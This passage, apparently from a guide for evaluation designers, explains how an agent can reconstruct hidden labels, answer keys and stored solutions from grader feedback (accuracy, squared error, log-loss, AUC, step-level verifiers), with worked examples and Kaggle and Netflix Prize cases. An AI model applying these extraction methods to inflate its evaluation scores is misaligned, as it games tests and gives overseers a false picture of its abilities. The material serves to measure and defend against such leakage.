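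Ordinary accuracy works almost as well. The agent first labels everything 0, and the score reveals how many labels are 0. Suppose it gets 480 right out of 1,000. It then changes the first ten labels to 1, and the score rises to 484. The true labels for those ten must include four more ones than zeros, so seven are ones and three are zeros. Every later score can serve as a weighing in the same way, revealing how many ones are in the group of labels the agent changed.

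The savings grow with the number of labels. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012), Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that identifying *n* labels takes at least about 2*n*/log₂ *n* queries and that about 3.17*n*/log₂ *n* are enough. Later designs need only about 2*n*/log₂ *n* queries when *n* is large. That formula gives about 200 queries for 1,000 labels, but it is exact only as *n* approaches infinity. A standard design that extends the four-part example takes 255 queries for 1,024 labels.

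The counting bound gives a minimum of only 101 queries for 1,000 labels because it treats all 1,001 possible counts as equally likely. But if the labels are like coin flips, a group of 500 will nearly always contain between 225 and 275 ones, so most of the possible counts almost never occur.

Labels with few ones take fewer queries to recover. If 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, there are about 2²⁸² ways to choose them. Each query that counts the frauds in a group has at most 51 possible answers, so identifying the fraudulent payments takes at least 50 queries. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) shows that the number needed is never more than a constant factor above this kind of bound.

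Targets with more than two options per position resemble the board game Mastermind, in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player reports how many pegs have the right colour in the right position and how many have the right colour in the wrong position. With four positions and six colours, there are 1,296 codes and 14 possible replies. Three replies could in principle separate all the codes, since 14³ = 2,744 is more than 1,296, and the fourth guess would then be the answer. The best strategy takes 4.34 guesses on average, according to *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012), so in a game this small an agent can get very close to the minimum of four.

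Working out the answer key to a multiple-choice exam from its scores is a version of Mastermind in which the grader reports only how many positions are correct. If the number of options per question stays fixed, the number of guesses needed again grows roughly as *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Focardi and Luccio showed that certain attacks on bank customers' PINs are also an extended version of Mastermind.

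An agent can be guaranteed to find a long code without a clever search. Chvátal proved that 2*n* log₂ *c* + 4*n* + ⌈*c*/*n*⌉ guesses are enough for *n* positions and *c* colours, and *Hardness of Mastermind* (2011) adds that an agent can compute each guess quickly. A secret string of 20 characters from an alphabet of 64 has 2¹²⁰ possibilities, but an agent could identify it in at most 324 guesses if the grader scored them by Mastermind's rules.

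### What wrong replies change

Graders make mistakes, and an evaluator might add some deliberately. The Rényi–Ulam game covers the case where the agent knows a limit on the number of wrong replies but not which replies are wrong. One player thinks of a number, the other asks yes/no questions to find it, and up to a fixed number of the answers may be lies.

Finding a number between 1 and a million takes 20 questions if every answer is true. With one possible lie it takes 25, a result by Pelc that *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) proves in a simpler way. The counting argument explains most of the increase. If the questioner asks *k* questions, each number now fits *k* + 1 transcripts, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Since there are only 2ᵏ transcripts, *N* numbers require

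*N* × (*k* + 1) ≤ 2ᵏ.

When *N* is even, the smallest *k* that satisfies this condition is also enough, according to Pelc's formula, which *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) reproduces. Allowing for one wrong answer raises the number of questions needed from 10 to 14 for 1,000 candidates, and from 40 to 46 for a 40-bit target.

Allowing more lies adds only a few questions. The same count gives a minimum of 55 questions for a 40-bit target with three lies. The questions can also be simple. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) proves that if any strategy reaches the minimum with three lies, then some strategy reaches it by asking only whether the number falls within a set of at most four intervals.

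Wrong replies add many more queries for an agent that can only guess one candidate at a time. *On the Rényi-Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (2021) proves that when each question can cover at most *q* of the *n* candidates, each additional wrong reply allowed adds at least ⌊*n*/*q*⌋ questions. An agent that names one of 1,000 candidates at a time has *q* = 1, so a single possible wrong reply raises its worst case from 999 queries to at least 1,999. If the agent can ask about half the candidates at once, the same wrong reply adds only four questions. Occasional wrong replies therefore give the most protection to graders that were already hard to exploit.

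Random errors have no fixed limit, but small ones may not protect the answer much either. Boreale and Pampaloni describe an attacker who tries to find one patient's record among ten by asking two questions about details such as age and postcode. The attacker picks the right record 60% of the time when the answers are true, and still 53% of the time when the source randomly shifts each reported age by up to a year.

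### Minimum and actual numbers compared

The table below compares the minimum number of queries, found by counting, with the number that is enough in the worst case. "Acceptance rule" refers to the rule with conditions on 40 properties.

| Hidden target | Reply | Minimum from counting | Enough in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2⁴⁰ strings | Right or wrong | 40 | 2⁴⁰ − 1 |
| One of 2⁴⁰ numbers | Too high or not | 40 | 40 |
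| One of 2⁴⁰ numbers | Yes or no to any question, with one possible lie | 46 | 46 |
| One of 1,000 numbers | Too high or not | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptance rule | A failing case | 2 | 81 |
| 1,000 binary labels | Number right | 101 | About 200 to 250 |
| 20 characters from an alphabet of 64 | Mastermind's two counts | 16 | 324 |

The two numbers differ by more than a factor of about 40 only in the row for right-or-wrong guessing. For the other kinds of reply, an evaluator should assume a capable agent can get reasonably close to the minimum number of queries.

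### High scores without the full answer

An agent often doesn't need to identify the target exactly. If 1,000 labels are like coin flips, an agent that learns 800 of them and guesses the rest will get about 900 right. The counting bound still applies if *p* is redefined as the largest prior probability that any single submission scores high enough. To be sure of 90% accuracy on 1,000 such labels, an agent needs at least 54 exact scores, compared with 101 to be sure of every label.

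The difference can be much larger. If a rule accepts only one of 2⁴⁰ combinations, finding it may take a trillion right-or-wrong guesses. But without learning anything about the rule, an agent can submit a program that rejects everything, which is wrong about only that one combination. The program will almost certainly get a perfect score if the grader tests it on randomly drawn combinations.

### When the answer is hard to compute

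A query count also leaves out the work of interpreting the replies. Even if the queries and replies rule out every answer but one, the agent may be unable to find that answer in a reasonable time.

Stuckman and Zhang prove in *Mastermind is NP-Complete* that deciding whether any Mastermind code fits a given list of guesses and scores is NP-complete. This means that a fast method that worked for every such list could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

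Stuckman and Zhang's proof translates one of those problems into Mastermind. The problem is to choose a given number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. They give every point and every link its own colour. For each link, they write a guess containing the link's colour and the colours of its two end points, with a score showing that exactly two of the three are in the code, so the code must include the colour of at least one end point. Another guess and its score fix how many point colours the code contains. Any code that fits all the scores therefore gives a valid choice of points.

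Deciding whether any code fits a list of scored guesses remains NP-complete when the grader reports only the number of right positions, as on a multiple-choice exam. *On the Algorithmic Complexity of the Mastermind Game with Black-Peg Results* (2009) shows this and also that an agent can still find the code efficiently if it knows only the length and the alphabet. NP-completeness gives an evaluator little protection because it concerns the hardest lists of guesses, and an agent chooses its own. In the example with four parts, the flagged groups were chosen so that a little arithmetic recovers the labels, and Chvátal's guesses are also quick to compute.

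Computing exactly how much a grader leaks can be hard. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that when the grader is given as a logical formula, deciding whether even one query can reveal anything is NP-hard. In their construction, the grader discloses a hidden bit only to a submission that satisfies a complicated formula, so finding the leak requires finding such a submission. The counting bound avoids this difficulty because it requires only the number of possible replies and the agent's prior.

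## Checking numeric scores and error metrics

An agent usually knows the formula behind a grader's numeric score, so it can treat each score as an equation and solve for the hidden values.

### Mean squared error

Suppose the hidden target is a list of *n* numbers, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and the agent submits *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The mean squared error *E* is the average of the squared differences. Multiplying out the squares gives

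*n* × *E* = Σ*y*ᵢ² − 2Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + Σ*x*ᵢ².

The agent chose the *x* values, so it can compute the last term. The first term is the same for every submission, and a submission of all zeros reveals it. Every later submission then gives a linear equation in the hidden values. The simplest choice is a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. If *E*₀ is the error of the all-zero submission and *E*ⱼ is the new error, then

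*y*ⱼ = (*n*(*E*₀ − *E*ⱼ) + 1) / 2.

So *n* + 1 submissions recover *n* numbers. Here is the calculation for three:

| Submission | Mean squared error | 3 × drop from the first error | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 31 | | |
| 1, 0, 0 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 28 | 9 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 26 | 15 | 8 |

An agent that knows the third number is positive can skip the last submission. The first error shows that the squares of the three numbers add up to 93, and subtracting 4 and 25 leaves 64, so the third number is 8. If the grader reports the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), the agent squares it first.

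Rounding limits the accuracy of this method, but the agent can compensate by using a larger probe, which has a larger effect on the score. With 1,000 hidden numbers and an error reported to four decimals, the agent finds each number to within 0.05 using a probe of 1, and to within 0.0005 using a probe of 100.

One submission can be enough if the hidden values are whole numbers and the grader accepts extreme submissions. Suppose the agent knows that each of the three numbers is between 0 and 9, and submits 125, 1,250 and 12,500. The grader returns 52,538,406. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting the squares of the submitted numbers leaves −212,907, which is 93 − 250 × 852. The squares of the three hidden numbers add up to at most 243, which is less than 250, so 852 is the only multiplier that fits. The hidden numbers are its digits in reverse order, 2, 5 and 8. A grader that rejects values outside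 0 to 9 blocks this submission, but not the four in the table.

### How Netflix Prize teams used the leaderboard

The Netflix Prize asked teams to predict about 2.8 million hidden film ratings. The leaderboard showed each submission's RMSE, to four decimals, on a random half of these ratings, called the quiz set. Scores on the other half, the test set, decided the winner.

*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how the winning team combined its models. The best weights for a blend depend on how closely each model's predictions match the true ratings, which the team couldn't see. But the only unknown in the weights was the sum Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ for each model, which the equation above gives from the model's quiz error. The team already knew the variance of the quiz ratings, so it didn't need an all-zero submission.

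The team could not work out individual ratings this way, because changing one prediction within the five-star scale moves the RMSE by less than 0.00001, which usually leaves a four-decimal score unchanged. The team learned one number per model, for about 820 sets of predictions, which was enough to fit the blend to the quiz set.

Töscher and colleagues also estimated how much this inflated the quiz score. With 800 sets of predictions, ordinary regression would make the quiz RMSE look about 0.0007 better than the test RMSE. They used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and estimated that it removed about 0.0003 of this gap. The remaining 0.0004 or so is tiny compared with an RMSE of 0.856, so nearly all of the blend's performance would have carried over to fresh ratings. The gap still mattered because the prize required a 10% improvement, and the team couldn't be sure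 that 10.09% on the quiz set meant at least 10% on the test set.

The winners of KDD Cup 2011, a contest to predict music ratings, took the method further. In *A Linear Ensemble of Individual and Blended Models for Music Rating Prediction*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues used an all-zero submission to find the missing term, which let them estimate any blend's leaderboard score without submitting it. They estimated 21.0253 for the final blend. After some further adjustments to the predictions, the actual score was 21.0147. The contest allowed one submission every eight hours, but the team could compare as many blends as it liked between submissions. As with the walking robot, counting queries would miss most of this testing.

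### Absolute error

If a grader reports the absolute error on each case separately, an agent can find each hidden number exactly with two guesses. Suppose the number is 7.3 and the agent guesses 10. The error is 2.7, so the number is either 7.3 or 12.7. A second guess of 12.7 gives an error of 5.4, so the number must be 7.3. Any second guess works if it differs from the first, because the two candidates are equally far only from the first guess.

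The agent can do this for every case at once, so two submissions are enough for a thousand cases. One is enough if the agent knows a lower limit for the answers. For example, if a quantity can't be negative, a guess of 0 makes the error equal to the answer. The cylinder agent in *EdgeBench* probably needed hundreds of submissions because each of its cases contained many numbers.

An average absolute error over all the cases hides more, but the agent can still recover every answer. It can first submit a value below the possible range in every position, then switch one position at a time to a value above the range. The change in the total error reveals the hidden number in that position, so *n* + 1 submissions are again enough.

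### Log-loss

Log-loss, or cross-entropy, is a common score for submissions that give a probability to each possible class. For each case, the grader takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, then averages these values over all cases. A perfect score is 0.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two cases and three classes. The agent gives the first case probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ for classes 1 and 2, and the remainder to class 3. It gives the second case e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder. Each of the nine possible labellings then produces a different score:

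| True class of the first case | Second case is class 1 | Second case is class 2 | Second case is class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A score of 3 means that the first case is class 1 and the second is class 2.

For a larger test set, Whitehill works through the labels in batches. Cases with known labels get a probability close to 1 for the right class, which adds almost nothing to the loss. Cases for later rounds get equal probabilities for every class, which add the same amount whatever their labels are. The agent subtracts that amount to get the loss on the current batch, then tries every possible labelling of the batch to find the one that would produce that loss.

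The batches have to be small because different labellings can have nearly the same loss. In one example with four cases, two labellings gave losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488, which are identical when rounded to three decimals. Whitehill searched at random for probabilities that kept the losses well separated. For six cases, the best set of probabilities kept all 729 possible losses at least 0.0015 apart. For seven, no set kept them more than 0.0001 apart.

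Whitehill tried the method in a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The task was to sort images from cervical cancer screening into three classes. The leaderboard reported the log-loss on all 512 test images, and contestants could submit five times a day. The method recovered every label in 98 rounds, or about 20 days' worth of submissions. Whitehill reached a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without training a model or downloading the images. The final ranking used a larger test set, three-quarters of which the leaderboard had never scored, and Whitehill's entry fell to 225th.

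Hiding which cases count towards the score does not prevent the attack. In a simulation with 2,048 cases, of which the grader scored a fixed 512, Whitehill's method first worked out how many cases counted and then recovered their labels in batches of four. The share of labels it got right depended on how many decimals the grader reported:

| Decimals reported | Labels recovered correctly |
|---|---|
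| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

Guessing would get 33.3%. These figures overstate how well rounding works, because the batch size stayed at four. Kaggle's graders often treat any probability below about 10⁻¹⁵ as 10⁻¹⁵, so a single confident mistake can add up to 34.5 to the total loss, or 0.067 to the average over 512 cases. An agent that tested one label at a time could therefore work out each label from a score with only two decimals, but it would need four times as many queries.

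### All the labels from one score

A single log-loss score can reveal every label if it is reported to enough decimal places. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows this for binary labels. The attacker assigns a different prime number *p* to each case and submits *p*/(1 + *p*) as the probability that its label is 1.

The log-loss adds logarithms, so undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product. If *N* is the number of cases, *L* is the score and *T* is the product of all the (1 + *p*) terms, then

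*T* × e^(−*NL*) = the product of the primes whose labels are 1.

Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so this product identifies the labels. For five cases with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, *T* is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. A score of about 0.747 gives a product of 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The second, third and fifth labels are therefore 1, and the others are 0. Three decimal places are enough to distinguish all 32 possible labellings in this example.

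Each extra label doubles the number of possible labellings, so the score soon lacks the precision to tell them apart. In simulations with ordinary double-precision arithmetic, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all the labels from one query for up to 10 cases, but never for more than 47. Recovering five labels per query worked reliably, even for 10,000 cases. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, they recovered every label with 5,000 queries, and the calculation took about 53 milliseconds.

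These experiments are a better guide than the paper's general formula for limited precision. With 64-bit numbers, the formula would allow about 3,000 labels per query, but by the counting bound, a 64-bit reply can't identify more than 64 labels with certainty.

Noise has a similar effect to rounding. If the agent knows the largest possible error, it can choose probabilities that keep the possible scores more than twice that error apart, so the noise can't make one labelling look like another. Using one query, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all the labels for up to 12 cases with errors of up to 0.01, 8 cases with errors of up to 0.1, and 6 cases with errors of up to 1. With several queries, they recovered all the labels at all three noise levels.

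The method needs probabilities extremely close to 1, though, which a grader can reject. With 1,000 labels and a probability floor of 10⁻¹⁵, no label can move the average by more than 0.0345, so noise of up to 0.1 in either direction can hide a single label from any one query.

In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) extend the single-query attack beyond log-loss to squared error and several other common losses. They also build a neural network that carries out the attack while looking like an ordinary model, so requiring agents to submit a model instead of a list of predictions is not a reliable defence.

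### AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a submission ranks cases with binary labels. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the submission gives the positive case the higher score.

A single AUC can reveal every label in a small test set. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four cases, submitted scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that the scores rank correctly, so the number of pairs here must be a multiple of four. That requires two positives and two negatives, with one pair in the wrong order, and only the labels 1, 0, 1, 0 fit. A perfect AUC would have revealed less, because three different labellings fit it.

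In a larger set, an agent that knows how many cases are positive can use a high AUC to work out the labels at the top and bottom of the ranking. Whitehill's example has 45 negatives, 55 positives and an AUC of 0.985, which means that about 37 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked cases were positive, at least 38 negatives would rank above it, producing more than 37 wrongly ordered pairs. All seven must therefore be negative. By the same argument, the top 17 must be positive.

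Whitehill also proves that the number of labellings that fit a given AUC can grow exponentially with the size of the test set. However, *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) counts the labellings exactly and finds that adding cases can at first reduce their number.

Neither result says much about an agent with many queries, because AUC can also count labels. Suppose the agent submits 1 for a chosen group and 0 for every other case, and the grader counts tied pairs as half right, which is the usual rule. If *a* of the *n*₁ positives and *b* of the *n*₀ negatives are in the group, then

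AUC = ½ (1 + *a*/*n*₁ − *b*/*n*₀).

With 500 positives and 500 negatives, a group of ten gives an AUC of 0.504 if seven are positive and 0.502 if six are. Each query therefore reveals how many positives a group contains, as in the coin-weighing problem, so the same designs recover all 1,000 labels in about 250 queries.

### Accuracy and the boosting attack

Accuracy on binary labels also permits coin weighing, but that requires exact scores and carefully planned submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a cruder attack that needs neither:

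1. Submit *k* random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each case, submit the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

For example, suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels and the agent submits 1,000 random lists. A random list gets about 2,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of about 32. About half the lists score above chance, and these average about 2,025 correct, so each of their labels has a 50.6% chance of being right. A majority vote over these 500 lists gets about 61% of the labels right. In general, the gain over chance is roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* labels, so doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions.

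The gain does not carry over to cases the leaderboard doesn't score. Blum and Hardt simulated 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The final submission appeared to beat chance on the leaderboard but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

This attack is inefficient, since a weighing design would recover all 4,000 labels exactly in fewer than 1,000 queries. But it works even if the agent doesn't know which cases count, and it tolerates errors of up to 1/√*n* (about 0.016 here) in the reported score, so rounding to two decimals doesn't stop it. People can do something similar by accident, for instance by trying many variants of a model and averaging the ones that scored best. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a rule for when a leaderboard should release a new score, to resist this kind of overfitting.

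Ordinary use of a leaderboard seems to do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The differences between the public and private scores were within the range expected from chance.

### More than two classes

The boosting attack is much weaker when there are many classes. With 50,000 cases and two classes, the number of right answers in a random submission typically differs from its average by about 112. With 1,000 classes, the average is 50 and the typical difference is only about 7. The lucky submissions are barely better than the others, and few of them vote for the right class in any given case.

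Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that an agent with no prior knowledge and relatively few queries can beat chance by at most order √(*k*/(*cn*)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *k* is the number of queries, *c* the number of classes and *n* the number of test examples. The number of queries needed for a given gain therefore grows at least in proportion to *c*. The efficient attack they analyse guarantees a gain of only order √*k*/(*c*√*n*), so the number of queries it needs grows with *c*². A designer should assume growth in proportion to *c*, because the proof doesn't rule out a better attack.

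A good model removes much of this protection by narrowing down the possible classes. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, on which standard models are about 75% accurate. Their most effective strategy considered only a model's top few guesses for each image. Considering only the top two makes the problem nearly binary again. Their best attack still raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points with 5,000 queries.

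The number of classes in ImageNet may help explain why it has remained a useful benchmark. Researchers have probably tested models on it thousands of times, yet the models that scored best on it also did well on newly collected images.

Extra classes give less protection against exact recovery. For *n* labels and *c* classes, Feldman and colleagues cite a bound by Chvátal of order *n* log *c* / log(*n*/*c*) queries, which grows roughly with the logarithm of *c* while *c* is much smaller than *n*. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) studies the case where the agent has too few queries to recover every label and tries to get as many right as it can.

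### Estimating the number of queries for a given score

A designer can estimate how long a hidden target will last before releasing any scores:

1. Write down the formula for the score, the number of hidden values it covers and the number of decimals in the reply.
2. Work out how far one hidden value can move the score, allowing for the most extreme submission the grader accepts.
3. If that is more than one unit in the last decimal, assume that the agent can read individual values or count labels in groups. If it is less, allow about one query per value.
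4. Compare the result with the number of queries an agent can make in the time available.

The table applies this to 1,000 hidden values, assuming that the grader scores all of them, adds no noise and keeps every probability at or above 10⁻¹⁵.

| Score | Hidden values | Decimals reported | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error on each case | Numbers | Any | 2 |
| Mean squared error | Numbers | 4 | 1,001 |
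| Mean absolute error | Numbers in a known range | 4 | 1,001 |
| Log-loss | Binary labels | 5 | 84 |
| Log-loss | Binary labels | 2 | About 250 |
| AUC | Binary labels, 500 of each | 3 | About 250 |
| Accuracy | Binary labels | 3 | About 250 |
| Accuracy | Binary labels | 2 | About 1,010 |

For the error metrics, the agent recovers each number only as precisely as the rounding allows.

The figure of 84 for log-loss comes from packing 12 labels into each query. The agent chooses probabilities so that the first label changes the average by just over 0.00001 and each later label changes it by twice as much as the one before. The twelfth changes it by about 0.021, still below the maximum of 0.0345. If the score has only two decimals, each query can reveal only two labels this way, and counting labels in groups works better. If the agent gives each case in a group a probability of about 0.99996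 for label 1, every 0 in the group adds about 0.01 to the score.

Labels are harder to recover from an accuracy score rounded to two decimals, because changing one label moves the score by only 0.001. The agent first finds two submissions that differ in a single label but have different rounded scores, which takes about a dozen queries. The better of the two is just above a rounding boundary. Starting from that submission, the agent changes one other label at a time. The original label was right if the rounded score drops and wrong if it stays the same. Rounding to two decimals makes full recovery about four times slower.

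These numbers apply to an agent that starts with no information about the labels. If an honest model already predicts 800 of the 1,000 labels with high confidence, the agent needs to query only the other 200. With log-loss reported to five decimals, that takes 17 queries. At the pace of 400 submissions in 12 hours, the agent would finish in about half an hour.

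## Checking step-by-step verdicts and partial credit

A step-level verifier grades each step of a solution separately. Partial credit is a score that rises with the share of the work that is right. Both help an honest agent find its mistakes, but they can also make a hidden solution much easier to extract.

### From 390,625 submissions to 40

Suppose a solution has eight steps. The agent has five candidates for each step, and exactly one of them matches the grader's stored solution. If the grader judges only the whole solution, the agent may have to try all 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. If the grader judges each step as the agent adds it, the agent needs at most five tries per step, or 40 in all.

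If each of *L* steps has *b* candidates, an agent can need *b*ᴸ tries to find the solution when the grader returns one verdict on the whole solution, but only *b* × *L* when it returns a verdict on each step. With five candidates per step, going from eight steps to nine raises the first number from 390,625 to 1,953,125 and the second from 40 to 45.

Other replies about steps can be cheaper still. The averages below assume that every candidate is equally likely.

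| Reply to each submission | Most submissions needed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution right or wrong | 390,625 | About 195,000 |
| Verdict on the newest step | 40 | 24 |
| Position of the first wrong step | 33 | 17 |
| Verdict on every step at once | 5 | 4.8 |

If the grader reports the position of the first wrong step, the agent can submit complete solutions. Each failure rules out one candidate, and the agent never needs a separate query to confirm a right step. There are only 32 wrong candidates, so the agent succeeds by the 33rd submission at the latest. If the grader marks all eight steps even when an early one is wrong, the agent can test a candidate for every step at the same time, as with the four-digit code. Five submissions are then enough, however long the solution is.

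A verdict on the whole solution protects the answer only if the grader checks every step. If it checks only a multiple-choice final answer, the agent can skip the steps and guess.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the same kind of saving for language models in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their generator writes a string one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a "process verifier" accepts a partial string only if some continuation would make it acceptable. In their simplest case, only one string of *D* bits is acceptable and the generator picks each bit at random. Writing whole strings until one passes takes 2ᴰ × *D* generator calls on average, because each attempt uses *D* calls and succeeds one time in 2ᴰ. Checking each bit as it appears reduces the average to 2*D*. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million. Botta and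 colleagues also note that an agent can try every token at each position, which takes at most the vocabulary size times the length, the same *b* × *L* as before.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) consider a generator with a probability of at least α of producing a correct next step when the earlier steps are correct. Without a verifier, its chance of getting all *L* steps right may be only αᴸ, which is 1 in 390,625 when α is 1/5 and there are eight steps. With a reliable verifier, it can redraw each step until a candidate passes, which takes five draws per step on average. Some steps take longer because the generator can repeat rejected candidates, but a limit of 30 draws per step still lets it finish all eight steps at least 99% of the time. Several weak generators can also share the work, such as one good at calculus and one good at induction, as long as at least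 one of them has a fair chance at each step.

### When a search counts as extraction

This saving is why people build step-level verifiers, so an agent that uses one to find a solution quickly isn't necessarily cheating. The search counts as extraction if the verdicts come from a stored solution to this particular problem, because it would stop working without that solution. If the verifier instead works from the problem statement and general rules, the agent could run the same search on a problem that nobody has solved. This is the fresh-target test applied to the agent and its verifier together.

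Balcan and colleagues describe a procedure that uses stored solutions legitimately. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are stored, they can replace a human expert. A partial solution gets a yes if it matches the beginning of a stored one, and a no otherwise. An agent could pass those problems by extracting a solution from these replies, but the procedure uses them to train a verifier, which then judges new problems without any stored solutions. A good score on the new problems is evidence of what the generator and the verifier can do together.

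Which number the evaluator reports also matters. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study how to find a correct response efficiently when each verdict takes a lot of resources. Their method ranks candidates with a rough reward model and requests verdicts on the most promising. They got these verdicts by comparing maths answers with the known answer and running code against hidden tests.

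The method succeeded on 100% of the problems for which the model had produced at least one right candidate. The search stops only when the verifier accepts something, so that figure is little evidence of the model's skill, and it would be a mistake to report it as the model's accuracy in mathematics. The informative result is that the method used 2.9 times less computation on maths and 5.5 times less on programming than the most efficient fixed policy that also always succeeded.

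### Proof checkers and reference matching

Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, stores no solution. It needs only the theorem, which the agent can read, and a fixed set of logical rules. The agent could run a copy on its own machine and get the same replies, so the replies can't contain information about a hidden target. The counting bound doesn't apply, because there is nothing to extract. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, an agent that succeeds after a million failures has still found a proof. (The evaluator does need to make sure that the agent hasn't changed the theorem or added a convenient assumption.)

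A grader that matches steps to a reference solution can look much like a proof checker to the agent, because both return yes or no for each step. But the matcher's verdicts depend on the route the reference solution takes, and every yes reveals part of that route. An evaluator can tell the two apart by submitting a correct solution that takes a different route, which a proof checker will accept and a strict matcher will reject.

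Verdicts on validity also give a search less guidance, because a valid step may not lead to a complete proof. Suppose that three of the five candidates at each step are valid, but only one sequence of eight steps completes the proof. With a reference matcher, the agent can still find that sequence within 40 tries. With a proof checker, it may have to explore every valid partial proof. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁷ = 3,280 of these, counting the empty one, and each has five possible next steps, so the search can take 16,400 verdicts. Most theorems have more than one proof, which makes the search easier.

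Balcan and colleagues similarly distinguish between correctness and progress. Their basic definition of a correct step doesn't require any progress towards the solution. Their result on improving weak generators is most relevant when the verifier checks each step for both.

A grader can reveal a solution it hasn't stored if it reports whether a partial solution can still succeed. Suppose an agent must choose numbers from 4, 7, 9 and 15 that add up to 19. The agent proposes 4, and the grader answers yes, this can still work. The agent then tries adding each of the other numbers to 4 separately. The grader answers no for 7, no for 9 and yes for 15, so the agent finds the solution, 4 and 15, in four queries.

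Botta and colleagues use this kind of problem, the knapsack problem, to show that finding a solution can be NP-hard even when checking one is easy. With a long list of numbers, the grader would have to solve the problem itself to produce its replies, and the agent's score would mostly measure the grader's work.

| The grader accepts a step if it… | Stores a solution? | Most verdicts needed in the eight-step example |
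|---|---|---|
| follows from the earlier steps | No | 16,400 |
| can still lead to a complete solution | No | 40 |
| matches the reference | Yes | 40 |

Many step-level verifiers are language models, which make mistakes even when they judge a step's validity instead of comparing it with a reference. Suppose a verifier accepts every right step but also 2% of wrong ones, and one in five of the agent's candidate steps is right. About 7% of the steps it accepts will then be wrong, and 46% of the finished eight-step solutions will contain at least one wrong step. The score is too high even though the agent has extracted nothing. Balcan and colleagues treat the two kinds of error separately because the generator can usually try again if the verifier rejects a right step, whereas later steps may build on a wrong step that it accepts.

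### Self-correction that relied on the answer key

Early research on self-correction shows how easily a stored answer can inflate a result. In 2023, several papers reported that language models reasoned better when they reviewed and revised their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of these experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The model revised an answer only if it was wrong, so it could never change a right answer into a wrong one.

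Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, allowing up to two rounds of revision. They then removed the label, so the models had to decide whether to keep an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, label decides when to stop | Two rounds, no label |
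|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The first version of the paper also compares the revisions with random guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a wrong first answer leaves four. Two rounds of guessing among those four, without repeats, would find the right one half the time, and four rounds would always find it. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two rounds of guessing would halve that, raising its score to 87.9%, and its own revisions reached 89.7%, barely better than guessing. For GPT-4, guessing would have reached 91.0%, well above the 85.5% from its revisions.

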